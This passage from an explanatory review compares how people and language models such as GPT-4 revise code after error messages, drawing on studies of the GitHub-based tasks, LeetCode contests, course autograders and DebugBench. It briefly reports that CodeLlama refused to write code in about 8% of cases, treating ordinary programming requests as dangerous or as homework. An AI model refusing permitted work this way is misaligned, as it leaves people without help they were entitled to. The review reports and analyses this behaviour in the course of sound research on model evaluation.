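The highest human score was 81.25%, about 23 points above GPT-4's final score of 57.81%. However, people had up to 17 revisions and GPT-4 had four, so these scores don't compare them on equal terms.

Of the 52 tasks that people eventually solved, eight took more than four revisions. GPT-4 might also have solved some of its remaining 27 tasks if it had been allowed more than four. Its fourth revision solved no new tasks, which suggests that further revisions would have helped little, but the second had added only one task before the third added four. GPT-4 would have needed 15 more tasks to reach 52, so it probably wouldn't have caught up. The experiment didn't test this, and the table allows a fair comparison only up to four revisions, by which point people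 had solved 44 tasks and GPT-4 had solved 37.

The 81.25% also depends on how long the volunteers were willing to keep trying. They could stop whenever they liked, and they left 12 tasks unsolved. The figure still suits Xie and colleagues' original purpose, because it shows that people can solve at least four-fifths of the tasks with enough attempts.

### GPT-4 on the `monitors` task

Xie and colleagues attribute the students' larger gain to people making better use of error messages. Besides the totals, their evidence is a case study of `monitors`. The volunteer solved it in three submissions, deleting a faulty call after the first error message and adding the label "acc" after the second.

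GPT-4 had the same instructions and the same file. The file already contained the function's first line:

`def monitors(self, outputs={}, **kwargs):`

The `={}` makes `outputs` optional, and the instructions also call it an optional dictionary. GPT-4 replaced this line with one of its own:

`def monitors(self, outputs, targets):`

This version required two inputs, one of which GPT-4 had made up. The test called `monitors` with no inputs, so the program crashed with the message `monitors() missing 2 required positional arguments: 'outputs' and 'targets'`. The error message showed exactly what was wrong, and the correct first line was still in the prompt.

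GPT-4's first three submissions were identical. In the last one that Xie and colleagues print, it rewrote the body of the function and changed the label from "accuracy" to one built from a class name, but it left the faulty first line unchanged and got the same error. Xie and colleagues call this behaviour "stubborn" and write that models often show it. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in *Seq@K* and found that some newer models also resubmit failed answers unchanged.

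Correcting the first line wouldn't have been enough to pass, because the body of GPT-4's function also gave `targets` to a function that accepts only `outputs`, and GPT-4's label was wrong. GPT-4 could have learned the right label only from a failed test, but its programs always crashed before the test reached the line that checks the label, and the tracebacks printed for GPT-4 never mention the label.

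The volunteer saw the label because the second submission ran to the end and failed only when the test checked its result. A simple program that finishes can reveal more of what a test requires than an elaborate one that crashes at the start, so the two sides received different information from the tests even though they had the same access to them.

The case supports part of Xie and colleagues' explanation. GPT-4 failed three times to act on a clear message about a simple mistake, and no gap in the instructions can explain that. The volunteer's last step is weaker evidence of debugging skill, because the volunteer supplied a requirement that the instructions should have stated. Xie and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it can't show how often GPT-4 behaved this way on the other 63 tasks.

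### Did GPT-4 learn anything from the errors?

GPT-4 recovered 11 tasks, but some would probably have passed on a second try without any feedback. Xie and colleagues didn't test this on the 64 tasks, but their results for the full benchmark allow a rough estimate. GPT-4 solved 37.21% of the full benchmark with one sample per task, and its pass@5 was 42.67%, so four more samples without feedback solved about 9% of the tasks it failed with one. At that rate, resampling would have recovered about three of GPT-4's 38 initial failures.

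GPT-4 recovered 11 tasks, so the test results probably helped it with several of them. This estimate may overstate how much the feedback helped, because Xie and colleagues sampled with little randomness. They note that more randomness would probably have raised pass@5.

Other work also suggests that GPT-4 could use raw test results. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 and three other strong models improved more with results from a full set of tests than from a partial one, and that they didn't rely heavily on a simulated novice's comments to use those results. Weaker models needed the comments. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that generating fresh samples worked better than self-repair for small code models, and that showing the smallest models their test output made the results worse.

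GPT-4 in early 2024 could therefore probably use error messages, though not especially well. The first revision also suggests it could use them, since GPT-4 and the students each gained six tasks from it.

### Other reasons why people gained more

The volunteers may have gained more for reasons that have little to do with reading error messages. Wrong submissions carried no penalty except lost time, so the volunteers had no reason to polish the first one, and their early submissions were often rough drafts that just called functions already in the file. Finishing such a draft counts as a recovery, even if the volunteer learned nothing from the error message.

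People also made more careless mistakes. Xie and colleagues mention missing colons after an `if`, which most programming editors flag and running the code would expose. At least some volunteers were evidently submitting code they hadn't run. Such a mistake makes the first attempt fail even when the idea is correct, but takes only a few seconds to fix.

Slips could explain the difference in recovery rates if they accounted for 14 of the volunteers' 42 initial failures and the volunteers later fixed them all. Removing those tasks would leave 8 recoveries out of 28, or 29%, the same as GPT-4's rate. Fourteen would be a lot of slips, however. It would also mean that the volunteers were weaker debuggers than their recovery rate suggests but stronger programmers than their first attempts suggest, since, slips aside, they would have had the right answer at the first attempt on 36 tasks, ten more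 than GPT-4.

A similar effect can make a model look good at retrying. CodeLlama-70B, an open model from Meta, went from 30.92% with one sample to 47.18% with ten, overtaking GPT-4, although it received no error messages. In about 8% of cases it had refused to write any code, treating the request as dangerous or as a student's homework. Some of its gain probably came from extra samples that contained code where earlier ones had been refusals.

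Rough drafts and slips both use up submissions, so they should have lowered the volunteers' score at any fixed number of attempts. They therefore can't explain the volunteers' lead after four revisions, if that lead is real.

Web access could be that cause. A volunteer who got an error from an unfamiliar library could look up its documentation before trying again, whereas GPT-4 had only what it had learned in training. The volunteers used outside resources on 32 of the 64 tasks, and their lead was seven tasks. If they would have failed just seven of those 32 without looking things up, the lead would disappear. The paper doesn't report their scores separately for the tasks where they searched, so the size of this effect is unknown.

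GPT-4 also had an advantage, because its training data probably included many of the original functions, which had been on public websites for years. Xie and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's first attempts were better because it was trained on code from many fields. The students had to work in fields they didn't know, and would have had more to learn after a first failure.

Better use of error messages remains a plausible part of the answer, given the `monitors` case and GPT-4's stall after the first revision. The table alone can't separate its effect from that of web search or the habit of submitting early. An experiment could do so by giving both sides the same broken programs and error messages, and letting both or neither search the web.

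### Tests that GPT-4 wrote itself

GPT-4 wrote most of the tests and all of the instructions for the tasks on which it was compared with the students, which probably gave it an advantage. A model may, for example, write tests that assume the same conventions as its own programs, such as returning an empty list rather than `None` when there is nothing to return.

Xie and colleagues checked for this by grading GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on two sets of tests for the same tasks, one written by each model:

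| Tests written by | GPT-4's score | GPT-3.5's score | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.28% | 39.69% | 6.59 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.35% | 38.34% | 3.01 points |

GPT-4's lead was more than twice as large on its own tests as on GPT-3.5's. Xie and colleagues conclude that tests written by models may favour the model that wrote them, and they combined the two sets to reduce the effect. Because only two models wrote tests, the result could also mean that GPT-4's tests were better at separating strong programs from weak ones. Adding GPT-3.5's tests lowered every model's score by four or five points but didn't change the ranking of the four models compared.

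The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4's tests also favour it over people. If they do, the students probably compare better with GPT-4 than the table shows, both at the start and after four revisions. The difference between the two leads is 3.6 points, or about two of the 64 tasks. An effect of that size would halve GPT-4's lead on the first attempt.

GPT-4 failed the `monitors` task even though it had written the test and the instructions. The test requires the label "acc", which the instructions don't mention, and GPT-4's answer used "accuracy". The label probably came from the original GitHub function, which would explain why neither GPT-4 nor the volunteer guessed it.

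Later studies disagree about how serious such bias is. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found it strong enough that each model ranked itself first. They worked mainly on translation, and a model both wrote the test material and graded the answers. Each role added to the bias. In Exec-CSN, answers are graded by running tests, so only the bias from writing the material carries over. *Silencer* (2025) found that model-written benchmarks could also underrate some models.

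The closest evidence on code is more reassuring. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) tracks how models' scores changed at each stage of building a coding benchmark with DeepSeek's models. The stage in which DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the tasks helped DeepSeek-R1 itself, but it also helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3, which had written the code. The paper judges the overall bias towards DeepSeek's models to be minimal. A bias of a few points in Exec-CSN therefore seems more likely than one large enough to reverse the result, but a few points matter when GPT-4's first-attempt lead is only six.

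### A partial replication, and newer models

No direct replication with newer models appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest study is *RepoST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group. It uses 296 new tasks built from GitHub repositories created after August 2024, partly so that models wouldn't have seen the code in training. Nine computer science students attempted 27 of the tasks, with no task given to more than one student. As before, they could search the web but not use AI, and they saw the test results after each submission.

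The students solved 33.3% of the tasks with their first submission and 81.5% by the end, close to the 34.4% and 81.3% in the earlier experiment. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 released in May 2024, solved 39.5% of the 296 tasks on the first attempt, 48.3% after one repair, 52.4% after two and 53.7% after three. As in the earlier experiment, the model scored higher on the first attempt and the students scored higher at the end.

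The submission budgets again differed, and here an equal comparison is less favourable to the students. Xie and colleagues report that 37.0% of the *RepoST* tasks (10 of 27) took more than five submissions to solve. If all ten were eventually solved, the students had solved only 12 tasks (44%) within five submissions. If the ten include the five tasks that nobody solved, they had solved 17 (63%). GPT-4o's 53.7% after four submissions lies between these figures. The students' score also has a margin of error of nearly 20 points because it comes from a sample of only 27 tasks, while GPT-4o's score covers all 296. The follow-up therefore confirms that students solve many more tasks if they keep trying, but not that they overtake the model at an equal number of attempts.

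CodeBenchGen provides better evidence on missing requirements. Some students had failed because they couldn't tell from the code what a function was supposed to do. Xie and colleagues therefore took the tasks that came with a docstring and tested GPT-4o on them, varying the docstring. On the first attempt, GPT-4o solved 39.6% with no docstring, 42.4% with the programmer's original and 61.0% with a longer one that GPT-4o had written after seeing the finished function.

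Using the better description instead of the original docstring raised the score by more than 18 points, whereas three rounds of repair had raised it by 14 points on the full set. The longer docstrings may have revealed some details of the solution as well as its purpose. Even so, a large share of first-attempt failures on such tasks seem to come from descriptions that are too vague to follow. In those cases, the gain from revision partly measures how well a programmer can work out what the task's author wanted, as the volunteer did with "acc".

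Models have also become better at revising since GPT-4. *A-ProS* (2026) gave models three rounds of feedback on programming contest problems. Systems that used GPT-5 to write the programs solved 46 to 51 more problems than on their first attempt, and those that used GPT-4 solved 16 to 23 more. The reported percentages imply that GPT-5 started from about 39 problems and GPT-4 from about 15, so both at least roughly doubled their scores. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, kept improving from round to round, while GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 gained less.

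None of these studies included people, so they can't show whether a crossover with students would occur today, or where. They do show that GPT-4's results in the table are a poor guide to current models. Yen and colleagues also found that models can differ far more in revising code than in writing first drafts. On one set of short Python tasks, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart when each had five independent tries, and 51.7 points apart when each could see details of its failed tests between tries.

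## Comparisons built on contest rankings and course grades

Recruiting people for an experiment is expensive, and the two student experiments by Xie and colleagues covered only 64 and 27 tasks. Contest websites and university courses already have records of thousands of people submitting programs, seeing the results and trying again. A researcher can give a model the same tasks, let it resubmit under the same rules, and work out where its score would have ranked among theirs.

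Comparing models with people through contest rankings or course grades is easy because researchers don't control the conditions under which the people worked. A ranking or a grade doesn't show how long people worked, how hard they tried, or whether a friend or a chatbot wrote their code. Someone who opened the contest page and left after ten minutes may count the same as someone who kept trying until the end.

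Exams are better controlled. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, copied ChatGPT's answers onto an exam sheet by hand, and the graders marked it without knowing which of the 201 sheets it was. ChatGPT narrowly passed with 20.5 of 40 points. GPT-4 would have scored about 17% more, matching the average student. But this was a written exam, so neither ChatGPT nor the students had run their answers. Records of people revising their code come mostly from contest sites and homework.

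### GPT-4 on LeetCode tasks

Hou and Ji (2024), in *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, took 100 tasks from 25 LeetCode contests and 15 tasks from five GeeksforGeeks contests. People use both websites to practise programming and to compete. The tasks are self-contained puzzles, and a LeetCode task comes with example inputs and their correct outputs. When a program fails, LeetCode returns an error message, which may include a test case the program got wrong.

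Hou and Ji tested seven models, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and pasted the models' programs into the websites by hand. GPT-4 had at most five attempts per task. After each failure, it received the same task again without the error message under "repeated prompts", or received the error message under "feedback prompts". Another strategy added a Python code interpreter, which let GPT-4 run its program on the examples before submitting it, and later on the test cases it had failed.

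These are GPT-4's results in Python on the 84 LeetCode tasks published after its training data ended, with recovery rates calculated from the task counts:

| Strategy | Solved on first attempt | Solved within five | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts | 35 (42%) | 43 (51%) | 16% |
| Error messages | 35 (42%) | 53 (63%) | 37% |
| Error messages and code interpreter | 47 (56%) | 61 (73%) | 38% |

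The number 35 appears twice because Hou and Ji used the same first programs for both strategies. This gives their comparison a good resampling control, which Xie and colleagues' experiment lacked. GPT-4 had failed 49 tasks. With four more tries, it solved 8 of them without error messages and 18 with error messages. The messages therefore account for 10 of the 18, so they clearly helped GPT-4.

The code interpreter's contribution is harder to determine. Between one and five attempts, GPT-4's success rate with the interpreter and error messages rose by 0.25 on medium tasks and 0.18 on hard ones, compared with 0.14 and 0.08 with repeated prompts. Hou and Ji cite these figures as evidence that strategies with feedback benefit more from extra attempts. That is true, but error messages alone raised the rate on medium tasks by 0.33, more than the combination did. The interpreter seems to have helped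 mainly before the first submission, when GPT-4 could already catch mistakes by running the examples. The 56% pass rate with the interpreter is therefore not strictly a first-attempt rate. After the first submission, GPT-4 recovered at about the same rate as with error messages alone.

Google's Gemini Ultra solved 34 tasks on the first attempt, one fewer than GPT-4 without the interpreter. After four rounds of error messages, it had solved 40 and GPT-4 had solved 53. Meta's Code Llama often gave irrelevant answers to error messages, so Hou and Ji used repeated prompts for it instead.

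### Turning solved tasks into a rank

LeetCode ranks contestants by points and breaks ties by time, adding five minutes for each failed submission. Hou and Ji counted one minute for each of a model's attempts, so a task solved on attempt *k* took

*k* + 5(*k* − 1) minutes

A model that succeeded on its third attempt was therefore scored at 13 minutes, so it would win a tie against a person who solved the same task on the first attempt after 15 minutes of careful work. The penalty is meant to discourage trial and error, but it puts a contestant who can write a program in a minute at little disadvantage.

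GeeksforGeeks takes off 5% of a task's points for each wrong submission and breaks ties by the time of the last correct one. Hou and Ji assumed that a model would be faster than anyone, so they ranked it above everyone with the same score.

By these rules, GPT-4 with the interpreter ranked above the 90th percentile in 18 of 26 contests and above the 85th in 21 of them. The 26 were the GeeksforGeeks contests and the 21 LeetCode contests held after GPT-4's training data ended. In three contests with more than 18,000 participants, it would have placed in the top 100. Most of the other models ranked around the 60th percentile.

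These percentiles depend heavily on who took part. More than 40% of the human contestants failed even the easiest task, so anyone who solved it was ahead of much of the field. Models did worse in other contests. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?* (2024) found that models beat 53.7% of users on average in LeetCode contests and did poorly in the harder contests on Codeforces, another competitive programming site.

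A rating can correct for the strength of the field. Codeforces gives each contestant a number that goes up or down with their results, as in chess. *Solvita* (2026) places a coding agent in the standings of a Codeforces contest and looks for the rating *r* that would explain its position. In the usual Elo form, the equation is

Σᵢ 1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *R*ᵢ)/400)) = the number of people who finished above the agent

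Here *R*ᵢ is the rating of person *i* before the contest, and each term of the sum is the chance that this person beats a player rated *r*. A player who finishes in the middle of a field of experts can therefore get a higher rating than one who beats 90% of a field of beginners.

A contest rating doesn't correct for differences in time or effort, and a model can get one without revising anything. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) estimates a model's penalties from *N* independent answers to each problem. If *k* of them are correct and the model submits them in random order, the average number of wrong submissions before the first correct one is (*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1). With two correct answers out of eight, the average is two wrong submissions. The model is then rated on the same scale as people who read the verdict on each failed program and thought about it.

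### How GPT-4 could beat contestants and trail students

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, graduate students overtook GPT-4 at the second revision. Hou and Ji's results appear to contradict this, although GPT-4 performed similarly in both studies. With error messages but no interpreter, it went from 42% to 63% over four revisions on LeetCode, and from 41% to 58% on the functions from GitHub. The GPT-4 versions and tasks differed, so the close match is partly luck. Still, most of the disagreement seems to come from what the researchers compared GPT-4 with.

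Xie and colleagues compared the language model with graduate students in computer science. Hou and Ji compared it with everyone who had entered a contest, including the many who couldn't solve the easiest task. Graduate students might well have ranked high in the same contests.

Contest puzzles also left people less to discover by trial and error, because a puzzle that thousands of strangers will compete on has to state its requirements. The GitHub tasks sometimes left requirements out. For example, the `monitors` task didn't specify the label "acc".

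Finally, Xie and colleagues ignored time when scoring, but contests use it to break ties, so a student who needed an hour and five submissions would lose every tie with GPT-4 in a contest. GPT-4 also had its interpreter in the contests but not in the comparison with students.

Hou and Ji don't report how many tasks people had solved after one, two or three submissions. Contestants may have gained more from revising than GPT-4 did, as the students had, and still finished behind it. The study can show that GPT-4 ended up ahead of most contestants, but not whether the lead changed between earlier and later submissions.

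### Tasks the model may have seen before

Old contest tasks have another disadvantage, which is that a model may remember their solutions from its training data. Researchers call this contamination.

Hou and Ji found strong signs that the models had seen older contest tasks in training. Four of the 25 LeetCode contests in their study, with 16 tasks in total, took place before September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 solved all 16 within five attempts, but even its best strategy solved only 73% of later tasks. If the older tasks were equally hard for it, GPT-4 would have had less than a 1% chance of solving all 16 at that rate. The gap was wider for GPT-3.5, which also solved every older task but only 28 of the 84 later ones.

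Four contests are a small sample, and they might have been easier than the rest, but probably not by enough to explain a fall from 100% to 33%. Hou and Ji left these tasks out of all their later comparisons. The other five models showed no such drop, but they may have seen solutions to the newer tasks as well, because their developers hadn't said when their training data ended and the Gemini models could also search the internet.

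Contamination distorts comparisons of revision because a memorized program usually passes on the first attempt, which raises the first-attempt pass rate and leaves fewer failures to fix. A model that has seen many of the tasks will therefore appear to write good first drafts and gain little from feedback, whatever its real skill at debugging.

Comparisons usually use only recent tasks, so that the model is less likely to have seen them in training. Entering a contest in real time is the simplest protection, since its problems are new to everyone. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) instead uses 83 obscure problems from regional contests and from exams in a competitive programming course at the National University of Singapore. None of the seven contests is on a major public platform, although some of the problem statements may be online. The paper adds the model to each official scoreboard as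 an extra team and ignores time penalties, which avoids guessing how many minutes a model's attempt should count for.

### Courses that let students resubmit

Many programming courses use an autograder, a program that tests students' homework and returns a score with comments, often within seconds. If students may resubmit until the deadline, a model can do the same, so the course can be used to compare how students and models revise their code.

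Finnie-Ansley and colleagues made an early comparison in 2022, using 23 problems from the tests of an introductory course. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's Codex model solved 43.5% of the problems on the first try, ignoring trivial formatting errors. With several attempts and the same penalties as the students, it would have placed in the top quarter of the class. Codex reached that rank by resampling, generating a fresh answer on each attempt, whereas the students could think about what had gone wrong.

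Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the eight projects of a Python course, worth 760 points in total. After each submission the model received the autograder's comments, and it continued until it had full marks or submitted the same program twice. The comments were written for learners and showed which requirement the program had missed. One comment, for example, was that a book's page count should be a whole number rather than text.

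| Model | First submission | After feedback | Points gained | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 407 (53.6%) | 505 (66.4%) | 98 | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 545 (71.7%) | 634 (83.4%) | 89 | 41% |

GPT-4 gained fewer points than GPT-3.5 because it had fewer left to gain, but it recovered a larger share of them. More than half of its resubmissions (34 of 56) were for a single project on debugging, testing and packaging, where its score rose only from 14 to 42 out of 95. The set-up favoured the students in some respects. Parts of that project needed tools the model didn't have, students could see which lines their tests had missed, and in other projects they could open data files too long for GPT-4's prompt.

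However, the results include no students. Savelka and colleagues compared the models' marks with those needed to pass, and judged that 83.4% would almost certainly be enough unless the course also set a minimum for each project. An earlier paper by the same group, *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023), reports that this course required at least 70% in every unit and 75% overall. Applying that paper's formula to GPT-4's marks gives about 83% overall, but only 58% and 67% in two of the eight units, so GPT-4 would have failed. A pass mark can't replace a human baseline, because it reflects what teachers decided was good enough.

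Some students on the same teaching platform resubmitted their code without looking at the feedback, which makes their gains harder to compare with a model's. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025) followed 199 students in a Python course at five American community colleges. Students who looked at the feedback between two submissions were more likely to improve their score. The feedback may not explain the whole difference, because more careful students may both read feedback and write better code. A model in a loop has every comment put into its prompt, so if it gains more than the average student, part of the reason may be that some students didn't read the comments.

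Other course studies from 2023 found similar or larger gains. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* reports that Popovici's ChatGPT results in a functional programming course rose from 68% to 86% after follow-up questions. Savelka and colleagues cite a test by Piccolo and colleagues on 184 bioinformatics exercises, where feedback raised ChatGPT's score from 75.5% to 97.3%, which is so high that the exercises can hardly distinguish a good reviser from a very good one.

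Newer models have been tested on harder exams. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a standardised test of office skills, in which a model writes code to produce documents with the right formatting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 36.2% in one turn and 68.8% as an agent in Codex, with an hour per task and free choice of tools. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6% in one turn and 53.0% as an agent in Claude Code. The reference score for people was 95.5%. Almost all of the agents' code ran, but they lost marks on details such as exact style names and colours. A wrong colour doesn't cause an error message, and the agents never saw the marking scheme.

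*Two Words, Ten Questions, and a Machine That Read the Source* (2026) recounts an anecdote from June 2026 in which a teacher in India set an exam that was supposed to resist AI. Two Codex agents scored 9 and 10 out of 10, one of them after recovering from three wrong guesses. With only ten questions and no student scores, this is weak evidence of how the agents compare with the class.

Recent course grades are a doubtful baseline. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the marks of more than 500,000 students at a Texas university between 2018 and 2025. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* reports that the share of A grades in courses exposed to AI rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level. The rise came from writing and coding homework, and in-person exam grades didn't rise as much. According to The Decoder's *AI is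 inflating student grades*, the increase was 16 points larger in courses where homework counted for more than the median share of the grade. If students had learned more, their exam results should have improved too. Homework scores from before 2022 are a safer record of what people can do by themselves, but those assignments are more likely to be in a model's training data.

### Percentiles among programs that passed

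*EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent version of this design to test seven models on 100 recent LeetCode problems in five programming languages. The models were among the best of late 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-5.2 solved the most problems with a single submission in four of the languages, from 84 in Python to 91 in Java.

They also let one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, revise its program up to three times after seeing LeetCode's verdict and error details:

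| Language | Problems solved, one submission | Problems solved, up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 79 | 87 |
| C++ | 84 | 99 |
| Java | 84 | 98 |
| Go | 82 | 95 |
| Kotlin | 75 | 95 |

Most failures had disappeared after three revisions, so a model of this kind has little left to gain on such problems. How much of the gain came from feedback is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues report no resampling control. The two columns may not even start from the same programs. In C++, the 84 programs that passed in the single-submission run took 266 milliseconds on average, or 22.3 seconds in total. The 99 that passed with revisions averaged 143 milliseconds, or 14.1 seconds in total. Adding 15 programs to a set can't make the total smaller. According to the paper's appendix, the loop stops once a program passes, so the second run probably began with new first drafts, and some of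 its extra successes may be luck. (Changes in LeetCode's timings could also have contributed.)

The comparison with people uses the percentages that LeetCode reports for each accepted program, which show how many other submissions it beats on running time and on memory. GPT-5.2's accepted C++ programs ran faster than 72% of submissions on average, and its Python programs faster than 68%.

The percentile covers only the problems that the model solved, so it doesn't mean the model is better than 72% of programmers. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved only 11 of the 100 problems in C++, mostly because its answers were in the wrong format or its code didn't compile. Those 11 programs beat 73% of submissions, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 90 correct programs did. Zhang and colleagues point out this selection effect and advise reading the percentiles together with the pass rate.

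Older results show that a model's speed ranking on LeetCode has little to do with its ability. In *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (2024), the accepted programs of CodeGen-6B, a small and already outdated model, ran faster than 73% of submissions on average. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025) reported 63% for OpenAI's o1-mini, a far stronger model. The two papers used different problems at different times, and LeetCode's ranking changes as people submit more programs. A weak model may also solve only the easy problems, where short programs are usually fast.

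The human programs are also a selected sample, because people who tried a problem and gave up have no accepted program to compare. Others may have passed, then read a faster solution in the discussion pages and submitted that. Hou and Ji used contest results rather than LeetCode's general acceptance rates because many past submissions may be copies of published solutions. Both studies of running time also had to assume that people wrote most of the earlier submissions. That assumption is reasonable for old problems but much less so for problems published in 2025, which anyone could paste into a chatbot.

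The mix of people a model is compared with also changes with the programming language. GPT-5.2 solved fewer problems in Kotlin than in Python (78 versus 84), but its accepted Kotlin programs beat 88% of submissions on running time. Kotlin has far fewer users than Python, and the people who submit in it may be less concerned with speed.

LeetCode's percentiles still show whether a model's working code is slow or wasteful by ordinary standards, and for the most part it isn't. A comparison of how people and models revise their code needs data that the percentiles omit, including each person's failed submissions, with their times, and the people who never passed.

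## How people and models use an error message

Contest rankings and course grades show the outcome of a series of attempts, but not what the programmer did between attempts. Suppose a function should add up the even numbers in a list, but a faulty condition makes it add the odd ones. To fix it, the programmer has to notice that the total is wrong, find the faulty line, decide whether to patch it or write the function differently, make the edit, and check that the new version works. A good error message makes some of these steps much easier but doesn't help with others.

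Researchers have measured models at most of these steps, often over hundreds of tasks. The evidence about people comes mainly from experiments with three programmers, 16 survey participants and two students, so it supports only rough conclusions.

### Noticing the failure and checking the fix

In most experiments, tests take care of noticing and checking.

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, look for bugs without the help of tests. The models reviewed 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not. Each model changed any code it flagged as wrong, then reviewed the result as if for the first time, and repeated the process.

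Without tests, the models often did more harm than good. With Flash-Lite on its most predictable setting and rewriting the whole file each time, in runs that started from correct programs, a review broke a working program 16.5% of the time and repaired a broken one 4.0% of the time. In runs that started from incorrect programs, repairs were slightly more common than breakages, at 10.1% against 7.3%. In some runs the model repeatedly added and removed the same change, and in some of these the program kept switching between correct and incorrect.

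Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that distinguished programs it judged buggy from those it judged sound. When they suppressed this pattern, Qwen stopped editing entirely, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the broken ones. Qwen evidently had something like a sense that code was buggy, but that sense was a poor indicator of actual bugs.

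Both models are weak by late-2026 standards. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often a programmer would break working code in the same situation. It does show how much a revision loop depends on its tests, which reveal failures and also keep the model from "fixing" a program that already works.

### Finding the cause

A crash usually happens close to the fault, and the traceback shows the line. A wrong answer is harder to trace. As Adnan and Kuhn explain in their study of execution traces, the bad value has to pass through the rest of the program before a test can detect it. The traceback then points to the line in the test that compared the results, wherever the fault is.

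A model that can't inspect a running program has to work out step by step what the program does. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will get 50 steps in a row right about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). A person with a debugger can read the values instead.

Models repair crashes more often than wrong answers. Arimbur sorted seven models' failures on HumanEval by type. The models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name, 66% of those with invalid syntax, and 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong result. The four models in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly but struggled with errors in logic.

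*DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on the same kinds of bug. The researchers collected working solutions to LeetCode problems and had GPT-4 plant bugs in them, which produced 4,253 broken programs in C++, Java and Python. The bugs are of 18 types in four groups: syntax errors, such as unclosed brackets; reference errors, such as calls to functions that don't exist; logic errors, such as wrong conditions; and combinations of two to four bugs in one program.

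Three programmers with over four years' experience each tried to fix 72 bugs, and together they covered 12 of every type. They could run the code and pause it in an ordinary programming editor, but couldn't use AI tools. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had to return a corrected program in a single answer without running any code.

| Kind of bug | Fixed by people | Fixed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 98% (82 of 84) | 88% |
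| Reference | 92% (44 of 48) | 80% |
| Logic | 81% (39 of 48) | 69% |
| Several bugs at once | 78% (28 of 36) | 62% |

The figures for each group are calculated from the results for the 18 types, with equal weight for each type. People fixed 193 of their 216 bugs, or 89%, and GPT-4 would have fixed about 78% of the same mix. (Tian and colleagues report 75.0% for GPT-4, which seems to give more weight to programs with several bugs.)

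People did better than GPT-4 in every group, but this doesn't show that they were better at reading code. They had about 20 minutes per bug, while GPT-4 took less than ten seconds. Tian and colleagues attribute the programmers' lead to good test cases and breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen line. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because it had planted the bugs and might have favoured kinds it could recognise.

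Tian and colleagues then gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the error messages from LeetCode. The messages helped with syntax and reference errors but made the models worse at fixing logic errors. *DebugBench* attributes this to the messages being too low-level to reveal a flaw in the reasoning, and adds that they can distract the model. Hou and Ji found that LeetCode's messages helped GPT-4 overall, so any harm is probably limited to certain kinds of failure.

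Writing out a diagnosis before editing seems to help models. Arimbur showed them the error and either asked only for a corrected function or first asked what the error revealed, what had caused it and how to fix it. Over two revisions, Llama 3.3 70B's pass rate rose by 12.2 points with the diagnosis and 6.7 without it. Qwen3 32B gained 7.3 and 3.7 points, and the small Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.6 and 9.8. Some of the difference is probably noise, because Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt pass rate varied by three points between runs.

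Sometimes a program fails because the task description leaves out a requirement. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) describes a task that asked for "the most common words in a dictionary", while its tests required only the top four, in descending order. The model had the tests in its prompt but didn't work out the missing requirement. It solved the task after a person read the tests and told it to sort the results, reverse them and keep four. The volunteer who found the label "acc" in the `monitors` test made the same kind of discovery.

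### When people explained GPT-4's bugs

In DebugBench, one program or one person did the whole repair, so a failure could come from a bad diagnosis or a bad edit. Olausson and colleagues separated the two steps in 2023. In their version of self-repair, the model first explains in words what went wrong, then writes a corrected program with that explanation in its prompt. Because the explanation is separate text, someone else can supply it.

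Code Llama repaired more programs when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained its bugs than when it explained them itself, and GPT-3.5 repaired more with GPT-4's explanations than with its own. In every case, repair with the stronger model's explanations also beat resampling, which repair with the weaker model's own explanations often hadn't done. The weaker models could therefore make better edits than their own explanations allowed.

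Olausson and colleagues tested the same idea on GPT-4, using explanations written by people. They took 40 programs that GPT-4 had written and that had failed their tests. The programs were for problems from APPS, a collection of Python problems at three levels of difficulty. Sixteen participants each spent about an hour explaining programs in an online survey, and two different participants explained each program. GPT-4 also wrote two explanations per program. It then wrote 25 attempted fixes for each explanation, which gave 2,000 based on the human explanations and 2,000 based on its own. The table shows how many passed all the tests.

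| Level | With GPT-4's explanations | With people's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.64% | 62.21% |
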